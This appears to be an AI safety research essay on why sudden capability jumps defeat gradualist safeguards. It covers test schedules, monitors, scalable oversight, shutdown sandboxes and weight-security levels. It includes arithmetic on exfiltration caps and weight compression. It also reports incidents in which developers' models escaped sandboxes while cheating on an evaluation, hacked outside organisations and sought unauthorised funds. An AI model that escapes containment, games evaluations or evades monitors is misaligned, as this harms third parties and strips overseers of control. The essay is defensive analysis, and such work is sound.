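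Even planning for the top of the range leaves about a one-in-twenty chance that the next record-setting model will exceed it, if the trend holds. Epoch AI's trend includes 13 record-setting models in about 21 months. Over another 13, treated as independent, the chance that at least one exceeds its range is about one half, so a margin that looks ample for the next release may be quite thin over the next two years.

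### Partial failure and false assurance

Whether a measure still helps after a jump is usually a matter of degree. For example, a monitor that catches 99 per cent of a model's attempts to do something forbidden has about a 90 per cent chance of stopping all of ten independent attempts. If a moderate jump lowers the catch rate to 90 per cent, that chance falls to about 35 per cent. The monitor still prevents most of the harm if each successful attempt does a little damage, but it has lost most of its value if one success is enough for a catastrophe.

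The breadth of a jump matters as well as its size. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scores 166 overall on Epoch AI's index. It scores a record 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167. A safeguard that depends on a model being weak at mathematics would have less margin left than the overall score suggests.

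A narrow jump may barely show in an overall score. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz discusses Model 2, an internal Anthropic model that was only 1.5 points ahead on the AECI index, about a month of progress, but made a big jump on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers. He guesses that the index understates the model because Anthropic built it for internal use and did not give it broad general skills. A company that watched only the index would have seen little reason to strengthen its safeguards against automated research.

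After a jump, a measure can keep its value, lose it, or do harm by giving false assurance. A measure that stops working does harm if people relied on it to take risks they would otherwise have avoided. For example, a company might connect its model to live networks and give it access to customers' data only because it has a monitor. If a jump then allows the model to evade the monitor, the company is worse off than if it had never had one. If the company had kept the model offline anyway, it would have lost only the money it spent on the monitor.

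False assurance is most likely when a failed measure looks like a working one. If a monitor raises no alarms, the model may be behaving well, or the monitor may no longer be able to detect bad behaviour. Garrabrant asks for designs that at least fail gracefully when capability changes. For a monitor, that could mean regularly inserting known bad behaviour and disconnecting the model if the monitor misses it. This would catch a monitor that has stopped working, but not one that still detects known bad behaviour while missing a new kind.

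### A flood wall and a fire door

The scheme should give sensible answers about familiar safety measures, such as a three-metre flood wall. The wall works whether or not anyone is watching the river. The town finished it years ago, and nobody is going to take it down during a storm. The strength condition applies almost literally, since it compares the wall's height with the river's last measured level plus its expected rise and an unexpected surge. If the river reaches 3.2 metres, some water comes over the top, but the wall still keeps out a good deal. At six metres, the wall makes little difference. If the town has built houses on low ground because it trusted the wall, a six-metre flood may do more damage than if the wall had never been built.

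A self-closing fire door also works without anyone noticing the fire, and it is in place beforehand. It can hold back a fire for only so long, but that gives people time to leave the building. Its main weakness is that people prop it open, because it gets in their way every day and a fire may never come. A thicker door would not fix that. Asking the four questions is useful because it reveals different weak points in the wall and the door, which helps people repair the right thing.

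The comparisons with floods and fires leave out an opponent that plans. An AI could study a safeguard beforehand or persuade its operator to let the AI past. The question about skill therefore matters more for AI than for floods and fires, and a margin measured against today's methods of attack may overstate a safeguard's strength.

A harder case is a measure that survives the jump but protects against the wrong danger. The river may stay below the top of the wall while rain that cannot drain away floods the town. A developer might protect its model weights so well that no thief can copy them, but if the model suddenly becomes able to help with a biological weapon, the danger may come from a customer with an ordinary account. The weights are still safe and all four questions get good answers, so somebody has to ask separately which harm the new capability makes possible and by what route.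 A broader jump opens more routes, which makes the survival of any one measure less reassuring.

### Choosing without a probability

People who plan water supplies or coastal defences also have to choose between measures without knowing which future they are preparing for. One method they use is robust decision making, which Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describes as a way of using computers to reach better decisions instead of better predictions. It is meant for deep uncertainty, in which people do not know, or cannot agree on, how likely different futures are.

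In robust decision making, analysts test a proposed plan against many plausible futures. They then look for the conditions in which it does badly, and use them to revise the plan or compare it with others. Groves, Molina-Perez and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, apply the method to climate policy and to water planning, where the recent past appears to be a poor guide to future conditions. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, stresses that the analysis covers several objectives as well as many scenarios, so a plan that does well on safety can still do badly on cost.

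A small example with invented scores out of 10 shows how this differs from betting on the likeliest future:

| Where the money goes | No jump | Jump worth five months | Jump worth two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent tests and quick responses | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Stronger protection in advance | 7 | 7 | 3 |

Someone who gives the five-month jump a 10 per cent chance, and ignores the two-year jump, would expect a score of 8.5 from tests and 7 from protection, and would choose tests. The expected scores are equal when the chance of a five-month jump is 40 per cent. An analyst who counts any score below 5 as unacceptable would choose protection, since it is acceptable both without a jump and after a five-month jump, though it scores 2 points less than tests if no jump comes. Neither option is acceptable after a two-year jump, so the list needs a third option.

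Such a table is helpful for AI safety because people can use it without first agreeing on takeoff speeds. Christiano and Yudkowsky would give the columns very different odds, but they might agree on much of their contents. The method also replaces the question "How likely is a jump?" with "How large a jump would make this plan fail?", which is sometimes easier to answer.

However, it cannot supply the numbers in the table. Water planners can calculate how a reservoir would behave in a drought worse than any on record, because they understand how water flows. Nobody has a comparable model of how a safeguard would fare against an AI system far more capable than any that exists. Running guesses through thousands of scenarios does not make them more accurate, and a danger that nobody thought to include will be missing from every scenario. The choice of 5 as the lowest acceptable score is also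 a value judgement, and lowering it to 4 would mean that tests pass too.

Robust decision making also tends to favour adaptive plans, in which people monitor some quantity and change course when it passes a set level. Such plans suit a reservoir that empties over months. For AI, an adaptive plan is itself a gradualist measure, and it fails if capability passes the set level and causes damage between two checks. Analysts who use the method for AI would therefore have to vary the time between checks and the time needed to respond across the futures they consider.

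## Which safety measures depend on gradual growth?

Five common safety measures depend on gradual growth: safeguards that developers switch on after a worrying test result, forecasts of when a danger will arrive, staged release, learning from small accidents, and using one model to oversee a slightly stronger one. In each case, people learn from a fairly harmless system and apply the lesson before a more dangerous one exists. A jump can leave them with no such system to learn from, or no time to apply what they learned.

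### Safeguards that wait for a test result

A developer that tests for a dangerous capability usually also looks for weaker ones that should appear first. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, call these precursor capabilities. For instance, a model that can exploit a simple flaw in a small program may, with more training, become able to break into a company's network. If the tests don't find the precursor, the developer assumes it can safely keep training until the next tests. If they find it, the developer has until the dangerous capability arrives to strengthen its safeguards.

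This plan works only if there is a precursor that evaluators can measure, and a wide enough gap between it and the danger. In the worst case, a model acquires the precursor the day after a test. The gap then has to cover all the growth until the next test, the growth while the developer responds, and any jump:

gap > monthly growth × (months between tests + months to respond) + jump

Suppose the gap is 12 points on Anthropic's index, the AECI, and the developer needs one month to respond. The 12 is a made-up figure because nobody has measured such a gap. The table shows how wide the gap would have to be if models gain 28.5 points a year, 1.9 times an earlier rate of 15.

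| Time between tests | No jump | Jump of 5.8 points | Jump of 15 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 16.6 | 22.4 | 31.6 |
| Three months | 9.5 | 15.3 | 24.5 |
| One month | 4.8 | 10.6 | 19.8 |
| One week | 2.9 | 8.7 | 17.9 |

A 12-point gap is enough with tests every three months if there is no jump, but not if there is one as large as Claude Mythos Preview's 5.8 points. Monthly tests would make the gap enough for a jump of that size. No testing schedule would make it enough for the 15-point jump, because that jump is larger than the gap.

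Barnett and Thiergart draw a similar distinction. Sometimes the gap between the precursor and the dangerous capability is shorter than expected, and the danger arrives before the next test. In other cases, a single cause produces both together, so there is no warning period. More frequent tests help in the first case but can't create a warning in the second.

Better supporting software can also cause a sudden jump, even without a new model. In one set of cybersecurity tests, GPT-4 Turbo exploited a common type of memory flaw in only 5 per cent of cases. Another team then connected the same model to better supporting software, without retraining it, and it succeeded in 71 per cent of cases at the first attempt and in all of them when allowed several. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can establish the minimum a model can do but not the maximum. A developer that tests only new models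 could miss this kind of jump.

How much a sudden jump matters depends on the danger. A developer worried about customers misusing a model can still test it after training and decide not to release it, however large the jump was, as long as nobody steals the weights. But if the worry is that the model itself will act against its developer's wishes, testing after training may be too late, because the harm could happen during training or internal use.

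### What developers say about their safety buffer

Developers set out their testing plans in published safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk. Google DeepMind's framework comes closest to describing the plan above. The company sets alert thresholds below the dangerous level, so that a test should raise an alert if a model might reach that level before the next assessment. It also says it may test more often, or move the alert threshold, if fast progress makes its "safety buffer" too small. But Stelling and colleagues found no description of the buffer's size or of what determines how often the company tests.

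DeepMind promises a new assessment when a later version of a model performs materially better, as it presumably would after a large jump. Stelling and colleagues object that testing should not depend on noticing jumps, because by the time a jump is noticed, it may be larger than the safeguards can handle. They are right that noticing a jump does not provide the missing safeguards, but a jump that triggers an assessment is much better than one that nobody investigates for months.

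Other companies are vaguer, and seven of the twelve scored 10 per cent or less for saying how often they test. Naver, a South Korean company, promised tests every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. Anthropic was the only company to give both a time interval and an increase in compute, though it has since replaced the version of its policy that the review covered.

It makes sense to use both a compute-based rule and a quarterly test. The compute rule catches a leap that comes from a much larger training run, but only the quarterly test would catch one that comes from a better training method. Naver's performance rule covers both cases in principle, but only if someone measures performance often enough to notice a sixfold rise. Cheap, frequent benchmarks could do this and prompt the more expensive tests for specific dangers.

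Several companies also put off deciding which safeguards they will use for more capable models. G42, an Emirati company, has four levels of safeguards and will define the measures for level 4 when its models need level 3. This is sensible if models reach the levels slowly and in order, but if a model goes straight from needing level 2 to needing level 4, its developer won't have defined the measures it needs.

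Magic, which builds AI for programming, goes further and delays completing the tests themselves. It promises to add a full set of tests for dangerous capabilities to its policy if one of its models scores above 50 per cent on a programming benchmark at the end of a training run. It will halt further development if adequate tests aren't ready. The halt would keep Magic from building a more capable model, but the company would already have the one that scored above 50 per cent and wouldn't yet know how dangerous it was.

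The review covers what companies have written down, and their actual practice may be better or worse. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) takes a similar view of the frameworks in general. It calls their effectiveness uncertain and notes that they rarely contain explicit numerical risk thresholds.

### Forecasts

Some developers, including Google DeepMind, also use forecasts to decide when safeguards have to be ready. This plan fails if capabilities jump, because the developer assumes that the next quarter will resemble the last.

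Better statistics would help only a little, because past scores contain little information about a method that has so far contributed nothing to them. AI researchers always know of many ideas that do not work yet. In *takes on takeoff*, the AI safety researcher Leo Gao points out that it is very hard to know which of them will suddenly start working with a few orders of magnitude more compute.

### Staged release and small accidents

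OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company used to expect AGI to arrive in one discontinuous moment. In that case, it says, the only thing to do is practise for the moment by treating today's systems with far more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI did this in 2019, when it initially withheld its language model GPT-2. The company now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, so it releases each system to learn how to make the next one safe, an approach it calls iterative deployment.

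Iterative deployment depends on each model being only slightly more capable than the last. If customers used the last model for a year without serious harm, that is good evidence about the safety of a slightly better model, but poor evidence about one that can do things the last one couldn't. According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, argued that the post biases the company towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. After a jump, evidence of danger would be especially hard to find before release, because nobody would have used a comparable model.

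MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's “How we think about safety and alignment”* asks what OpenAI means by "continuous" and says that its plan relies on unproven assumptions. OpenAI has since published a statement predicting "further capability jumps of equal or larger magnitude" from the next few years' systems. This may just mean fast progress, which iterative deployment can handle if the checks are frequent enough. But if it means leaps that nobody can foresee, OpenAI is relying on a premise of continuous progress that it no longer fully believes.

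Another kind of staged release, in which a developer gives a single model to a few trusted users first and to the public later, works much better after a sudden jump. If a model turns out to be unexpectedly good at breaking into networks, far fewer people can misuse it when 50 organisations have it than when 50 million do. Limiting access helps even if nobody has noticed the new skill. However, it doesn't protect against what the model does inside the developer's own systems, and it fails if the developer sees no trouble for a month and opens access too early.

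Developers can also learn from small accidents what their tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to keep working on a task for a long time. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved training and monitoring, and restored limited access. It concluded that the experience reinforced the value of iterative deployment.

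That seems fair, since OpenAI learned things that testing alone had not shown. But the episode is also a reason to worry about jumps, because the first visible failure after a large jump might be catastrophic. The tests had already missed the problem, and OpenAI could correct its mistake only because the first failures were small enough to recover from.

### Weaker models overseeing stronger ones

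As models become too capable for people to check all their work, developers hope to use other models to help. *Confirmation bias* (2025) defines scalable oversight as research into ways for a weaker system to reliably supervise a stronger one. In one version, recursive reward modelling, developers train a model to predict which answers people would prefer. Its predictions help to train a more capable model, which can then help to judge the next, and each model is only a little stronger than the one before it.

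Using each model to oversee a slightly stronger one depends on gradual growth, because a sudden jump removes the intermediate models. *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises 2024 research as finding that weak language models can judge stronger ones in some conditions, but not when the capability gap is too large. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues had models play games in which one side tried to deceive or escape and the other tried to stop it. The estimated chance of successful oversight generally fell as the stronger side pulled further ahead. Oversight in several small capability steps often worked better than in one large step, though not in games that favoured the deceiver.

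Every step must succeed, so adding steps also adds chances to fail. The games were simplified and the researchers told the models to behave deceptively, so the estimates are not reliable probabilities for real oversight. The general finding that oversight gets harder as the gap grows is much more plausible than any particular number.

After a jump, the developer could use the previous model to oversee the new one, but the previous model may be trustworthy yet too weak to understand what the new one is doing. A second copy of the new model is strong enough, but the developer has no more reason to trust the copy than the original. Using aligned models to help align their successors has the same problem.

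### A theorem that needs a model in between

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) is unusually explicit about its proposal's dependence on gradual growth. It proposes giving an AI the primary goal of switching itself off, with useful work as its second choice. The AI runs in a weak sandbox inside a much stronger one, and the off switch is between the two. An AI too weak to reach the switch does its work instead. One capable enough to worry its developers should be able to leave the inner sandbox, and it then switches itself off.

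Conitzer describes an AI by a list of scores, one for each capability. The proof rests on an assumption with four parts. For every dangerous combination of scores, there must be another combination, lower on every score, such that:

1. An AI with the lower scores, or with anything above them, can leave the inner sandbox.
2. The developers at some point try an AI whose scores lie between the lower combination and the dangerous one, and they finish evaluating it before they try anything stronger.
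3. That intermediate AI immediately leaves the inner sandbox and presses the switch.
4. The developers then immediately stop creating stronger AIs.

If all this is true, the developers will never create a dangerous AI. They would try an intermediate one first, it would switch itself off, and they would stop there.

Suppose that, on a single capability, a score of 5 is enough to leave the inner sandbox and a score of 8 or more is dangerous. The developers' models have scored 3 and 4, and the next one jumps to 9. Nobody has tried a model at 6 or 7, so the second part of the assumption is false and the proof fails. The conclusion is false too, because a dangerous AI now exists. Conitzer acknowledges that the assumption rules out large instantaneous jumps, and lists how to ensure that none occur as an open question.

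The valve might still work. The model at 9 can leave the inner sandbox, and if it has exactly the goal its developers intended, it will switch itself off even if nobody notices the jump. But the proof assumes this behaviour only of the intermediate AI. The model at 9 may also be able to leave the outer sandbox, and it might do a lot of damage before switching itself off, for instance to ensure that nobody ever switches it on again. The developers would no longer have a guarantee and would depend on having specified the goal correctly.

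The other parts of the assumption are hard to meet even without a jump. Developers would have to anticipate every dangerous capability when they built the inner sandbox, and they might respond to a shutdown by strengthening the sandbox and continuing. The theorem effectively shows how hard it is to design a foolproof arrangement, which is the purpose Conitzer gives it.

### What else a discontinuity would spoil

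Most of the measures above fail because people run out of warning or time. Gao is more worried that the methods for aligning AI will themselves stop working, or work much less well, after a discontinuity. This accounts for more than half of what he cares about in the debate over takeoff speed. He also lists several other things that a discontinuity would spoil:

- Research done before it may not transfer to the systems that come after.
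- People may feel safe because their methods worked on the earlier systems.
- There may be little time between a warning and the catastrophe, or the warning may come too late.
- People will find it harder to coordinate and slow down.
- They will find it harder to know when the critical period is near.
- Methods in which systems supervise slightly smarter ones will fail.

A sudden capability jump could make years of safety research obsolete. For example, a team might spend three years learning to detect bad intentions in the reasoning that models write down before they answer. If the next jump comes from a kind of model that does not write down its reasoning, much of that work would no longer apply, and testing models more often would not have prevented the loss.

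How much safety work carries over depends on what caused the jump. Gao distinguishes a system that starts working differently internally from one that gains more of something it already had and crosses a threshold. In the second case, some alignment methods would still break, but researchers might find properties that stay the same on both sides of the threshold and build on those. Researchers may not know in advance which kind of jump they are preparing for.

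### What it costs to make these measures stronger

Developers still have reasons to use gradualist measures. If growth is smooth, these measures work and let developers delay the expense of heavy safeguards until a model's capabilities require them. They also produce evidence to show sceptical colleagues or governments, which may make the measures easier to fund. Barnett and Thiergart think it dangerous to rely mainly on evaluations, but they want developers to continue them and admit that they have no adequate answer to what should be done instead.

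Developers can also make measures that depend on gradual growth less fragile by testing during training, so that they find a jump within days. Pausing a 12-week training run for one day of tests each week would add 12 days. The developer could avoid that delay by testing a saved copy while training continues, but if the tests take a week, the results describe a model that is a week out of date. Quicker tests would shorten the wait, but they are more likely to miss what a model can do with better tools or instructions.

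Taking smaller steps between models uses more compute. A developer going from a training run with 1 unit of compute to one with 100 could first train a separate model with 10 units, which would use 10 per cent as much compute as the final run. Doubling the size each time would require six extra models, from 2 units to 64, which together would use 126 per cent as much. But if some method begins to work only above 40 units, the developer would find out at 64 instead of 100. The model at 64 may still be dangerous, and a competitor that skipped the intermediate models may have finished first.

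A third repair is to widen the margin. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends testing for a capability both at its critical level and within a certain margin of it. Barnett and Thiergart want developers to set their limits much more conservatively than they would if tests were reliable. In the earlier example, raising the gap from 12 points to 18 would make quarterly tests sufficient for a jump of 5.8 points. However, the safeguards would take effect about two and a half months earlier, with the delays and restrictions they bring, for a model that probably doesn't need them yet. Most alarms would then be about models that are still harmless, which would add to the pressure that Barnett and Thiergart expect developers to face to find a quick, incomplete fix or dismiss the result.

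With quarterly tests, a developer would need a margin of about 25 points to withstand the 15-point jump, which is more than ten months of growth even at the faster pace. Its current models might already be within that margin. It would then have to turn the safeguards on now and leave them on, so they would no longer depend on a test.

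## Does security for model weights still help after a jump?

Security for model weights can still help after a capability jump, as long as the developer put it in place beforehand and it doesn't depend mainly on outwitting the attacker. A jump also makes this security more valuable, because anyone who copies the weights gets the new capability. If a thief has had undetected access to a developer's servers since March and the developer's model becomes much more capable in April, the thief can copy the new model without knowing that anything has changed.

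Developers can't recall a leaked copy of a model's weights, though they can correct many other mistakes by closing a customer's account, retraining a model that misbehaves or withdrawing a product. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The two models came from Meta and the French company Mistral.

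Stealing a model is also far cheaper than building one. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running such a model costs less than half a cent per 750 words or so. A thief could soon remove the refusals that a developer trains into a model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, reports that further training can do this, sometimes with just dozens of harmful examples.

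Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) also warn in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that a leaked system could keep getting more capable if AI agents can do AI research with little compute and little human help. The system might look manageable at first and become extremely dangerous months or years later. The researchers call the routes to such rapid improvement speculative, so this is a reason for caution more than a forecast.

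### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed more than 30 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords to bribing staff and breaking in with weapons. It sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defines a security level for each:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Multifactor authentication, basic access controls |
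| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort (OC2) | Weights on servers only, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Software interfaces that make copying hard, an insider threat programme |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state institutions (OC4) | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | Storage on a completely isolated network |

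Each level includes all the requirements of the levels below it. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop its class of attacker, but for SL5, RAND says only that someone could plausibly claim the system stops most attacks from that class.

The experts largely agreed on the lower levels and disagreed about the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND's levels provide useful shared terms for discussing security, but nobody has shown by experiment that a system built to SL4 keeps out the attackers it is meant to stop.

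Outsiders can only estimate which level developers have reached because, according to *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, this information isn't public. The speaker says weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own machines, including laptops, at the time of the talk. A developer that allows this falls short of SL2 by RAND's benchmark.

### How long the highest level takes

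In 2024, RAND wrote that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with security staff from AI companies and government, wants to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. The group's first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026), puts requirements with long lead times first, such as specially constructed buildings and new hardware, because developers can't add these at short notice. Clymer and colleagues estimate that most safety practices need more than two years of preparation.

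The task force wants developers to be able to activate SL5 within six months of choosing to do so. This makes sense if danger grows slowly, because SL5 would interfere with everyday work and developers have good reason to delay it. But a developer that waits for a test to reveal a jump will run the new model under weaker protection for up to six months. Waiting to activate SL5 therefore relies on gradual progress, even though the preparations for it would still help after a jump. A developer could avoid this gap by activating SL5 well before its models seem to need it, but it would then have to work with the inconvenience for an extra six months or more.

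The attackers that security has to stop may also change after a jump. The weights would be worth more to steal, and attackers might have better AI of their own. Thiergart and colleagues plan for an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of what is publicly known, working for years with up to $1 billion. If AI agents let each member of a 100-person team do the work of ten people, the team would have the labour of 1,000, though not necessarily the secret expertise or the access to other countries' systems. A group that RAND would put in OC4 today might then be closer to OC5.

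### Contests of skill and fixed limits

Much of security depends on the relative skill of defenders and attackers. Defenders try to find and patch flaws before attackers use them, and to recognise intruders posing as ordinary users. A capability jump can change who has the advantage in either task, especially if the attacker has the more capable model or is that model.

RAND recommends more independent layers of security against more skilled attackers, with two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of getting through each layer, the chance of getting through all eight is 0.4 per cent. If a jump raises the chance at each layer to 80 per cent, the overall chance rises to 17 per cent. Real layers are also less independent than this calculation assumes, because a model that becomes much better at finding software flaws would become better at defeating every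 software layer.

OpenAI has some evidence on detection from the model that misbehaved on long tasks earlier in 2026. It replayed situations in which the model had previously done things it shouldn't, but with improved monitoring. The new safeguards caught considerably more of this behaviour but not all of it, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. However, the people who designed the monitoring had already seen how this model misbehaved.

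Other defences depend less on whether the attacker is more skilled than the defender. An isolated network has no outside connection, so an attacker can't reach it over the internet. A cap on outgoing data limits how much can leave in a day, whatever the attacker does. In the SL5 draft, the weights sit in separate enclaves inside an isolated network. A physical limit on each enclave's connection should stop anyone from sending the weights out, even if every other protection fails. Staff would have to carry larger amounts of data on encrypted physical media.

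These limits have gaps too. RAND lists digital access to isolated networks as a known form of attack, and somebody could still walk out with a storage device. The SL5 draft therefore requires two people to approve critical operations. It also describes AI systems that try to copy themselves out as an insider threat, but leaves measures specific to them to later versions. Thiergart and colleagues expect defences against states to also protect against much of this threat. The physical defences probably would, but background checks on staff wouldn't help against a model.

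### How long a theft takes through a cap

Anthropic already caps outgoing data, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025). A cap gives more protection when the weights are larger. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 GB. If a thief could use the entire allowance, sending out the weights would take 10 days under a cap of 100 GB a day and 1,000 days under a cap of 1 GB a day. In practice the theft would take longer, because legitimate traffic would use part of the allowance.

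Compression makes model weights faster to steal. Ordinary users need a compressed model that still runs efficiently, but a thief can accept one that needs expensive repair afterwards. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps a thief in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*. They compressed a small, 1.5-billion-parameter model to a little over one bit per parameter, then repaired it with further training. The repaired model lost only 1.6 per cent of its accuracy on a broad test of knowledge. They estimate that attackers could compress models by 16 to 100 times.

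Those figures start from weights stored at two bytes per parameter, so for a model that already uses one byte they come to 8 to 50 times. Brown and colleagues also assume that the defender has a fixed chance of noticing the theft each day. With that chance set at 1 per cent, purely as an illustration, the numbers look like this:

| Data to send | Time at 100 GB a day | Time at 1 GB a day | Chance of finishing unnoticed at 1 GB a day |
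|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 GB (uncompressed) | 10 days | 1,000 days | 0.004% |
| 125 GB (8 times smaller) | 30 hours | 125 days | 28% |
| 20 GB (50 times smaller) | 5 hours | 20 days | 82% |

The cap still works as designed, but compression has shrunk the amount a thief has to send through it, so a cap chosen without allowing for compression could give false assurance. The bottom row may be too pessimistic because Brown and colleagues didn't try their method on a frontier model, and their evidence for the most extreme compression is how closely the compressed weights match the originals, not how well the repaired model performs. On the other hand, they found signs that larger models are easier to compress.

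To make the 20 GB theft take 1,000 days again, the developer would have to lower the cap to 20 MB a day. Brown and colleagues suppose that an average user of a text model receives ten pages, or about 30 KB, a day. At that rate, a cap of 1 GB a day is enough for about 33,000 users, and a cap of 20 MB for only about 670. The tighter cap is too low for a popular product, but it might well be enough for a new model that only the company's own researchers use, which is also the model most likely to have made an unnoticed jump.

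Defenders can also use compression. Ordinary text shrinks much more than weights usually do, so a lower cap on outgoing data can serve the same number of users. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) also suggests keeping the most capable model behind a weaker one. The weaker model would write the full answers for customers and ask the stronger model only short questions, so the stronger model would need to send out very few bits.

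RAND's experts argued heatedly about caps. Some thought caps were extremely useful and easy to combine with legitimate use, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Based on the arithmetic, both groups could be right about different models. A cap looks strong for an internal research model and much weaker for one that sends text, images and video to millions of people.

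### When developers' own models got out

The clearest recent test of containment came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models got out of an environment meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took full control of one, and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. METR, which investigated separately, counted about 1,200 agents, about 700 of which joined the attack.

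OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox before the models found a way around it. The sandbox gave the models access to an internal service for installing software. That service could reach the internet, so the isolation depended on it having no flaws the models could find. On a fully isolated network, the same flaws would not have let the models reach Hugging Face.

A sudden jump doesn't seem to have caused the breach. The main model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI later found that attempts to probe its systems had increased during a training run. An internal team had noticed disallowed internet access in late May, about six weeks before the break-in, but the leaders who handled a related incident in early July did not grasp its significance. The company missed warning signs that appeared gradually, and a real jump would provide fewer of them, which strengthens the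 case for protection that works even when nobody notices anything.

OpenAI's account mentions no theft of weights, but we can use its dates to check the earlier arithmetic. The models regained internet access on 8 July, and the alert that led OpenAI to uncover them came on 19 July. Over those eleven days, a cap of 100 GB a day would have let 1,100 GB through, enough for the whole trillion-parameter model. A cap of 1 GB a day would have let 11 GB through, too little for even the most compressed version.

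The breach prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. It found that several Claude models had reached the internet from supposedly sealed environments and hacked three organisations, as early as April, according to *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. One model planted malicious code in a software repository and tried to access money it had no permission to use. The center expects robust containment to take years to build, while capabilities advance much faster. Both companies discovered their models' escapes days or months late, which is decent evidence for that view, although the damage appears to have been limited in both cases.

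### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI paused some training after the breach while it rebuilt its research environments. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stronger sandboxes for any code that a model writes. It also describes network controls that isolate higher-risk and untrusted work from the internet, designed so that a single break-in does not by itself open a route out. The company also removed shared services that might be vulnerable. The strictest safeguards apply to work involving Astra or cyber models.

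OpenAI no longer relies on the sandbox alone. It now describes security as one of three safeguards that reinforce each other, along with monitoring and alignment. Automated monitors check activity whenever models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations, and whenever the more capable Astra uses tools at all. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the compute needed to run the models it covers.

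OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face, but here too the monitoring's designers already knew what to look for. The network changes are more likely to help after a jump because they reduce what a model can reach even if nobody recognises what it is doing.

OpenAI also expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models, so that protection improves along with capability. If the defending model is as capable as the attacking one, this could keep a contest of skill roughly balanced. Immediately after a jump, however, the only model that capable may be the new one, which the developer hasn't yet had time to check.

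### What locked weights don't prevent

Perfect security for the weights would not stop their rightful owner from using them to do harm. A misaligned model could also do harm without leaving the developer's servers. Clymer and colleagues worry that AI agents could run unauthorised copies of themselves on those servers, or falsify the results of safety experiments. An isolated network would keep such a model away from outside systems, but not from the research it was working on.

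Someone might also recreate much of a model without access to its weights. Shah and colleagues note that an attacker can approximate the weights over time by sending the model many questions, or train another model on its answers. They suggest limiting access to the model if these methods prove practical. Brown and colleagues say that models copied from answers usually perform significantly worse than the original, so capabilities spread more slowly this way than through theft. But a worse copy of a model that has just made a large jump could still be dangerous.

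If a new training method caused the jump, the method may be easier to steal than the weights, and a rival that learns it can train its own model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* describes how such knowledge is spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, and how some of it could get out in a brief conversation. A cap of 1 GB a day on outbound data wouldn't stop the theft of an idea that fits on one page. Weight security therefore helps most when the jump comes from a very large training run, because a rival without the compute can't repeat the run even if it knows how.

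Other developers catch up even without theft. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about four months behind the frontier. The UK's AI Security Institute put the gap on cyber tasks at four to seven months. So keeping a new model secure delays the spread of its capabilities by months, or longer if the developers of open models decide to withhold their models.

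A jump may lengthen that delay at first. If a developer with a four-month lead suddenly gains five more months, its lead grows to nine months, and theft would erase more of it. The lead shrinks again if others quickly find the same method. The extra months help only if people use them, as Anthropic tried to do with Project Glasswing. Long-lasting protection is still worth its cost because the same buildings and networks can protect each new model.

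### Concentration of power and outside scrutiny

Strong security keeps the most capable models in the hands of a few companies, and perhaps the governments that help guard them. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that believing only an extreme concentration of power can make AI safe is itself dangerous. In July 2026, more than 50 companies signed an open letter supporting open-weight models, which they said support competition and give businesses wider access to AI. The Center for AI Safety, which reports both, notes that the letter doesn't ask for every model to be open.

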